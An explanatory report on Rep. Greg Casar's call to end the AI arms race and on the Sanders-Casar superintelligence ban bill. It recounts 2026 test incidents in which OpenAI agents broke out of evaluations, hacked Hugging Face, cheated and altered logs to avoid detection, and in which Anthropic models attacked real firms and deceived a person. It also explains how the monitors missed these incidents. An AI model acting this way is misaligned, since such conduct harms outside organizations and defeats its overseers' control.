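# Greg Casar's call to end the AI arms race at the Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026

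## What happened at the Pro-Human Assembly, and who is Greg Casar?

The Pro-Human Assembly was a one-day meeting about artificial intelligence (AI) in Washington, D.C., on September 15, 2026. Its host was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from powerful technologies. One of the speakers was Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the US House of Representatives who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the group for the party's left wing in Congress. Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, in which companies or states compete to build more powerful AI first and each fears falling behind if it alone slows down.

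Twelve days earlier, he and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had announced a bill. Its main aims were to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all mental tasks) and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set rules. They unveiled the bill after the Assembly, on September 23, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

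### The Assembly

The Future of Life Institute has worked on the risks of new technology since 2014. Most of its work is now on AI, including a national advertising campaign for regulation to "keep AI safe and under our control," though it also works on nuclear, biological and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 it issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of 33 principles with signatories from left and right. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) summarizes the principles as saying that humans must remain in charge of AI, people should keep their agency and liberty, and AI companies should be accountable. The Declaration also calls for avoiding concentrations of power.

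The Assembly took those principles to Washington seven weeks before the midterm elections. NPR described an all-day event whose speakers hoped to convince Congress to work faster to curb the impact of AI. Curi (2026) wrote in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, a report published before the event by the news site Axios, that some speakers also wanted to turn public worry about AI into an election issue that might bring out supporters and sway undecided voters.

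The Future of Life Institute says more than 650 "leaders & advocates" attended. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, cites The New York Times as saying that several hundred people came. The two figures are compatible, though the more precise one comes from the institute, which hosted the event.

The best-known speakers were Sanders and Steve Bannon, a conservative podcaster who was a White House strategist in Donald Trump's first term. Casar got much less attention than these two longtime opponents, whose pairing was the focus of stories such as *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (Reuters, 2026) and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, Scripps News, 2026).

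The rest of the program was unusually mixed for a meeting on technology policy. Curi's list of scheduled speakers from the day before, which may differ from the final lineup, included Casar and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It also included Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had recently lost a congressional primary that centered on AI safety. Another scheduled speaker, the researcher Jacob Coxon, had worked for OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, and had quit Anthropic over safety fears. The list also named the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Catholic archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals.

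Several labor leaders were scheduled to speak, including Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. She asked for less than Casar did, telling Curi that elected officials should promise to make safety "as important as innovation." She cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that protects students' data as an example of progress. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from harm by social media and AI. She said she would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

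Curi (2026), reporting that afternoon in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, found that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but agreed much less on what those should be. They disagreed most clearly about China, where Sanders wanted a treaty and Bannon wanted to cut the country off from American technology. Appearing at the Assembly therefore did not mean supporting Casar's bill or a halt of any kind.

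### What Casar said

The progressive news site Common Dreams devoted a report to Casar's speech, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), published at 1:30 p.m. Washington time that day. No transcript or recording of the speech appears to be public, so a fuller account of its wording would be guesswork.

Two other phrases associated with the speech may not be Casar's. One is "history-defining moment," which Common Dreams put in quotation marks in the same headline without naming a speaker. Casar had used similar language in a September 3 video, calling a security breach at OpenAI an "unprecedented moment in the history of technology," Common Dreams reported. That makes him a plausible source for the phrase, but others who spoke during the day-long event also had reason to describe AI that way.

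The second phrase, "we all still inhabit this small planet," comes from the line Common Dreams used to summarize its report, again without naming the speaker. The line goes on to mention the air everyone breathes and the future of everyone's children. It closely follows President John F. Kennedy's 1963 speech on peace with the Soviet Union, with "still" added. Casar is the likelier speaker, since the report is about him and he had been comparing AI with nuclear weapons earlier in the month. Sanders, who called for a treaty with China at the same event, could also have said it.

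One more remark is definitely Casar's, though he may not have made it on stage. In her report of the day, Curi quoted him as believing that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections." He had some grounds for optimism, because over the preceding weekend leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves called for slower AI development.

Casar's reasons for wanting the race to end are better documented than the speech, because he had set them out repeatedly in the two weeks before it. When he and Sen. Bernie Sanders announced their bill, Sanders's office published a statement in which Casar said that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans." He argued that in four years the industry had gone from the first version of ChatGPT to models that nobody could properly control, while the technology remained, in his rhetorical comparison,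 "less regulated than the average food truck." His underlying argument was that capabilities had grown quickly while the law had hardly changed, and that this gap was dangerous. "Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control," he said.

In a broadcast interview from the same period, Casar said AI companies were admitting every few days that their models had escaped human control or defied human orders, and that Congress and the president had "essentially done nothing" about it (transcribed in Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). He wanted a ban on artificial superintelligence and a federal agency to monitor the most powerful systems.

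Casar used the Cold War to answer the worry that other countries would carry on if the United States stopped. In a second clip, Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, he recalled that the United States first made rules against individuals or corporations developing nuclear arms on its own soil. It then pursued what he called "aggressive diplomacy with allies and adversaries," arguing that they too did not want anyone to build something that could kill huge numbers of people. He added that the bill had export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology abroad, to keep the means of building superintelligence inside American borders.

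Casar also made an argument about jobs. He attacked the AI industry's "oligarchs" over the future they were planning for workers, in an interview covered in Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026), on September 6. This argument does not depend on superintelligence, because AI that stays fully under its owners' control could still put people out of work. The argument might persuade even voters who doubt the talk of catastrophe.

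### Who Casar is

Casar joined the House in January 2023, representing Texas's 35th district, which links parts of Austin and San Antonio. Before that he was a labor organizer and then a member of the Austin City Council. The Progressive Caucus, which has close to 100 members, chose him as its chair for the Congress that began in January 2025. Sanders, with whom Casar has partnered, helped found the caucus in 1991 while serving in the House.

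Casar is also the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the House's Federal Law Enforcement Subcommittee, according to his office's *Press Releases*. His work there includes surveillance, and in October 2026 he and Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio wrote to the FBI director demanding answers about the bureau's plans to expand its mass surveillance systems.

His plans for AI a month before the Assembly reflected the same interest. "You shouldn't lose your freedoms because of the development of AI," he said in August, in Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026). He was focusing on data privacy and limits on the use of AI for surveillance, and progressives hoped to find partners among civil libertarians on the right. On August 10 he also led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses, and on September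 2 he told both companies that their answers fell short, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

His position gave him a platform and a bloc of colleagues to persuade, but Republicans held the House majority in September 2026 and controlled its agenda. Their Speaker, Mike Johnson, had publicly rejected a moratorium on AI the weekend before the Assembly.

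### Frontier AI, superintelligence and loss of control

Fadel (2026) interviewed Casar about his bill on NPR's *Morning Edition* on September 14. The interview's title, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, mentions only the pause. A day later, Curi described the same bill as one to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions are accurate, but the pause and the ban are separate measures that apply to different kinds of AI.

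Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and analyzing documents, unlike a system built only to play chess or read X-rays. The model behind the first ChatGPT was close to the frontier in late 2022 and is far behind it now. Companies sell access to many of the current frontier models.

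Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all mental tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, sets a lower threshold. Its definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity," which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

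When Casar explained superintelligence to a television audience, he used neither of the tests in the bill's summary. In the clip from Grabien, he defined it as AI so powerful that it goes beyond human capabilities "to control it or turn it off." Suppose a system performs as well as skilled professionals in law, medicine and engineering, and its operators can shut it down whenever they like. It is not superintelligence by Casar's spoken definition, but it could well be under the bill's summary, because the first test there concerns ability, not control. A listener who knew only his simpler definition would expect the ban to cover less than it does.

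Loss of control happens when an AI system acts outside the limits its developers set and they cannot prevent it or promptly stop it. The system need not be superintelligent. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might get into another company's network during a test and do damage before anybody notices, even if it is worse than people at plenty of other work. Casar argues that if developers already fail to contain the models they have, they should not build far stronger ones. The incidents he cited directly support the claim that developers fail to contain current models. His conclusion about stronger models also depends on the assumption that control gets harder as ability grows, or at least does not improve fast enough to keep up.

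### A ban and a pause

The bill would permanently ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar summary gives no date or condition for ending the ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, including work on systems well short of superintelligence, until a new federal body was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

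The pause and the ban would affect a company about to train its next frontier model differently. Under the pause, the company would have to wait until the regulator had its rules and reviews in place, and could then seek to proceed under them. If the planned model met the definition of superintelligence, the ban would still forbid it after the pause ended. According to the summary, the end of the pause depends on setting up the regulator, not on a fixed date, so the length of the wait would depend on how quickly the government could do that.

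## Why did Casar make this call in September 2026?

Early in 2026, Casar publicly worried mostly about what powerful people would do with AI. By September he was also warning that its makers could not control it. Between July 21 and August 5, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests.

### From surveillance and jobs to control

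In February, news reports said the Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop safety requirements, including those against mass surveillance of Americans and AI command of pilotless drones. Casar responded in the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*. He accused the Trump administration of wanting to spy on Americans without a warrant and to let AI make life-and-death decisions with no human involved. He wrote that Anthropic should stand firm, but that such questions were "too important to be left to private companies alone." He mentioned "unaccountable AI systems," but his accusations were against government officials.

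His next big proposal was about jobs. On August 7 he introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from his office, explains how the tax would work. A large AI company would owe tax on its revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens it sold, whichever was higher. Tokens are small chunks of text, and companies usually measure and price the use of a model by them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no seller to tax, so a company that deployed one to cut its workforce costs would pay instead.

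The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, whose name recalls the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The announcement gave no starting rate for the tax, but the rate would rise if unemployment did.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who backed the bill, argued that the tax would raise little money if Silicon Valley turned out to be wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That is only partly true of the design described in the announcement. The tax rate depends on unemployment, but the tax itself falls on sales, so a company would still owe it for AI sold to employers who kept all their staff.

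Three days after introducing the jobs bill, Casar sent three letters about the security incidents. In one, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The 19 signers called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and said hospitals and banks could be at risk. They also raised the threat to jobs, combining Casar's older economic argument with the newer one about safety.

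The other two letters went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI letter, released by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), had 29 signers and 23 numbered questions, and the Anthropic letter had 22 signers and 17 questions. The signers of both requested logs of the incidents and answers by August 24. Most of the questions were about what had happened, who had been watching and what the company had known. But the signers also asked whether each company would keep pursuing AI that could "recursively" improve itself before it had guardrails to prevent similar incidents. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, possibly faster than people can follow. Researchers think it is one of the main ways superintelligence could arrive.

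In these letters, Casar asked for disclosure, hearings and federal guardrails, but not yet for a ban. Disclosure had drawn some Republican interest. On August 3, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, had joined its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, in seeking a briefing from OpenAI, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

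Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31, but neither released its logs. Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 2, complaining that the company had relied on "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. They could examine only June 26 to July 13, although the trouble had begun in May and continued after July 13. OpenAI had also not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or what risk level it had assigned them under its own safety rules.

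In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized limits. He faulted both companies for saying nothing about self-improving AI or about whether they would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no recurrence. The question about self-improving AI deserved an answer, but the guarantee was harder to ask for because no company could honestly promise that its security would never fail again.

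He and Sanders announced their bill the next day. A bill of that kind takes more than a day to prepare, so the ban was probably not his answer to the companies' replies. The reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on August 26 may have mattered more, because they showed that the best-known incident was far larger than OpenAI had first disclosed.

### What happened at OpenAI

All three companies were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer tests how dangerous a model could be as a hacker by telling it to break into a practice target. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the tests would measure the models' full capabilities. Testing this way is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

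On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped such a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), begins two months earlier, in May, when AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages and some got onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. Staff closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were communicating and online again.

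Starting on July 10, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another AI platform, and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise an alert until July 19, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day.

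OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety lab Redwood Research. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were running copies of a few models, so the counts measure the scale of the activity, not the variety of AI systems involved.

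Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI identified cheating, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorized communication and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals as contributing causes. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but continued anyway. Others refused to take part. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because many already had the answer they needed and had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it.

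OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control." It concluded that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but that monitoring had not covered these tests. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

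### What happened at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

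The most serious damage came from Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and it gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model then got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30.

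At that point Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. It relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. In the August 10 letter to the company, released by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), Casar and his colleagues pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behavior, and asked whether the company had tested its claim in any other way.

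A month later, Anthropic largely conceded the point, writing in its September 9 assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, adding clues that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

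Anthropic now described two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In the first, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and in the second, it is willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm. The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Casar had asked a week earlier whether the company could confirm that there were only three. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

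The assessment also contained findings in the models' favor. In all four incidents, each instance worked alone and stuck to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence from the company. By contrast, according to Casar's summary of the outside investigation, some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection.

Anthropic's finding does not cover a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tester had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In their letter to Anthropic, Casar and his colleagues cited a report that the model had created fake online profiles to pressure a person overseeing a software project. That would mean the model deceived an outsider, even if it hid nothing from its developer.

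Much less is known about Meta's incident. On August 5 the company confirmed that a model had hacked another company during testing, and it blamed a configuration error by Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's tests. Shepparton News quoted Meta as saying the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances." Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited an unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish "a full retrospective," but none appears to be public. Without one, outsiders cannot judge how long the intrusion lasted or whether Meta's explanation is complete.

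### Had AI escaped human control?

Politicians described the three cases as if they were the same. Sen. Sanders wrote to the three chief executives on August 10 that OpenAI had lost control of a model and that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control" (Office of Sen. Sanders, 2026). The same day, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) said that models from all three companies had "escaped test environments to hack other organizations."

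That description is fair only for OpenAI's case. Its agents broke through a barrier the company had put up, while Anthropic's and Meta's models went through an opening people had left by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) made this distinction days before either politician wrote. Casar knew this too, because his letter to Anthropic described the configuration error accurately, but the press release was less precise.

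Still, developers can lose control of a model that never escapes, if it oversteps their limits and they cannot prevent or promptly stop it. OpenAI's case fits most of that description, because the agents went beyond their assigned environment and were back online within days of the company's first attempt to shut off their access. But the incident is weak evidence that developers could not have kept control, because OpenAI had better monitoring available and had not applied it to these tests. Staff also began stopping the runs once they understood what was happening, and OpenAI did not report any agent continuing after staff had shut it down.

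Anthropic's case is less clear. Its instructions did not say which systems were off limits, so the models broke no explicit rule about targets, although plainly nobody wanted them to attack real companies. Detection was much worse than at OpenAI. Anthropic did not notice the January and April incidents for months, so it could not have promptly stopped the runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

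So Casar had good reason to say that companies were failing to control their models. The incidents do not show that humans have permanently lost control of AI, or that any of these systems is superintelligent. The models were trying to pass tests that called for hacking, with safeguards turned off. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. Anthropic thinks the same misbehavior would be unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies have an interest in saying so, and Casar objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about its safeguards without the logs. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation.

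His case for a ban depends more on how stronger models will behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which suggests that training can reduce the problem even as models advance. But 30% is still alarming, and Anthropic doubts how well the simulation predicts real-world behavior.

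Other findings support Casar's call. OpenAI saw complex cheating and unauthorized communication increase during a training run that contributed to its research model. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as fake. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. One investigator of OpenAI's incident wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

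These are strong reasons to require better isolation, monitoring and disclosure, whether or not they justify a ban.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people inside the AI companies also feared that AI could advance faster than their ability to control it. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

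The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities growing beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that society might need "the option to buy time," but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world deliberately set the speed of automated AI development.

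The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The list also included Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic and later on the program for the Pro-Human Assembly. According to Willison, the total had reached 1,324 by early August.

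Anthropic employees made up nearly half of the first day's list. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes figures that put the signers at roughly 10% of Anthropic's workforce, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These are small minorities, so the statement cannot show what most AI workers think, but it carries weight because some of the signers were senior.

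Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The statement was therefore not a staff rebellion. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it.

The signers disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down."

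Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, thought the wording was far too soft. He objected to opening with AI's benefits when, he said, experts disagree only about how likely AI is to destroy civilization.

The statement helped Casar because its signers described the same trap he did, but they did not ask for his remedy. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." The signers wanted governments to develop ways to slow or stop AI development in case that became necessary, while Casar and Sanders wanted to stop advanced development first.

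## What would the bill by Sanders and Casar do?

Besides the ban and the pause, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide which companies may build the largest AI models. It would also punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. A less publicized clause would ban systems that fall short of superintelligence, probably including some that companies already use.

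### From "forthcoming" to S. 5493

Sanders and Casar announced the bill almost three weeks before they released its text, and several news outlets wrongly reported that it had already been introduced. In their September 3 press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they called it "forthcoming legislation." Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* both reported that it was introduced that day, and MeriTalk gave the same date. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

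The bill's text appeared on September 23. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the proposal as unnumbered that afternoon, while Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the two lawmakers had introduced it that day. The bill is now S. 5493, according to the official Senate text linked in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

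Some outlets called Casar a cosponsor, but only senators can cosponsor a Senate bill. As a House member, he would have to introduce a matching bill in the House. News coverage gives only the Senate bill number and names no other cosponsors. If the Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### How capable is too capable?

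The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. On September 3, the sponsors' summary and press release already gave different definitions. The table compares them with the bill's text, as Stan describes it, and with the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025.

| Wording | Ability that would count | Other ways to qualify |
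|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sponsors' press release, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Bill text, September 23 | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
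| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None |

According to Roll Call, superintelligence usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that "match" people, and not only those that "surpass" them, would therefore also cover AGI, which several companies openly aim to build. By September 23 the sponsors had dropped "match" and replaced "a broad range" with "most," which narrowed the ban.

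The September 3 summary would almost certainly have covered a leading model of late 2026 that finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day and has helped prove famous theorems. Such a model can program, do mathematics, translate, and answer legal and medical questions at least as well as most adults, which is a broad range by any ordinary reading.

Under the September 23 wording, the answer depends on which people the regulator compares the AI system with. The system might well beat the average adult at most kinds of desk work. If the regulator compares it with the best specialist in each field, its theorems would help settle the question for mathematics, and its programming would help settle it for software, but the regulator would still have to assess most other fields. Neither Stan nor the Associated Press mentions a comparison group when describing the text.

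The model would remain legal under the Statement's definition. Helping to prove a theorem does not mean it outperforms every living mathematician, and to be banned it would also have to outperform everyone by a wide margin at nearly everything else.

So the same model could be banned, legal or open to dispute, depending on the wording. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, complained about this kind of problem on the day of the announcement in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He called the proposal naive about "the complexities in benchmarking," the measurement of AI ability with standard tests. A model's score can rise or fall with the tools, time and computing power it gets. He also feared that authoritarians could "play games with the rules." The later wording is stricter, but someone must still decide what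 to test and whom to compare the model with.

Ganglani (2026) was sure in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that nothing on the market met the definition, because the best models still failed tasks that a competent intern could handle. That underrates the models of late 2026. It would also be a poor defense in court, since a system can fail plenty of tasks and still outperform people at most tasks.

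He was more persuasive about the alternative test, which looks at danger instead of general ability. A system that could design a deadly pathogen might qualify even if it wasn't good at much else. But nobody can safely test whether an AI system could destroy or disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer this from narrower skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, took a different approach by including the ability to operate autonomously for long periods in its definition of superintelligence, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Evaluators can measure that ability more directly than general intelligence, but a system that can work unsupervised for long periods is not necessarily smarter than people.

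### The wider ban on "precursors"

The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic," so whether a model is actually superintelligent may matter less than it seems. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed one of them, even for use inside the company that built it.

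The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists an AI's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to help people do work they could not have done without the AI.

This list would probably prohibit the leading model from the example. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, so a model that can do a day's programming without help can do a good part of a researcher's job. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Schlangen argues that, by this description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now.

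He also cites METR, the evaluation group that investigated OpenAI's incident. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

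His reading is strong, but a court might decide that a model automates AI research only if it can do the whole job, including choosing which questions to study, and a press release would not bind the judge. Companies would find it harder to argue that their models lack the other traits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had already hacked real companies. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so a regulator would need a narrower test of deception than the one in Roll Call's brief description.

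Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a prohibition. But Casar presented the precursor clause as a ban when he spoke to reporters on September 23. The clause could disrupt the companies more than the pause would, because it would affect models they already have. Voters who hear only that Casar wants to ban superintelligence would probably not expect the bill to affect existing models.

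Because hacking by AI is a current risk, the clause weakens one of Marcus's objections, that the proposal focused too much on hypothetical future risks and left out current ones.

In an interview released on November 11, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against one item on the list, recursive self-improvement, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing Act. According to Schlangen, though, the term appears only once in the Act and is not defined. A narrower bill would therefore need more precise drafting than the Act.

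### Should the ban be permanent?

A permanent law has no expiry date, but a later Congress can repeal it. Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. But he objected to a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI, arguing that it would leave the United States behind and that only an act of Congress could undo it.

Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies build narrow AI tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy "only if and when" they convinced a capable independent authority that alignment, control and oversight were good enough. Marcus thought such a high bar would give companies an incentive to do the safety research needed to meet it.

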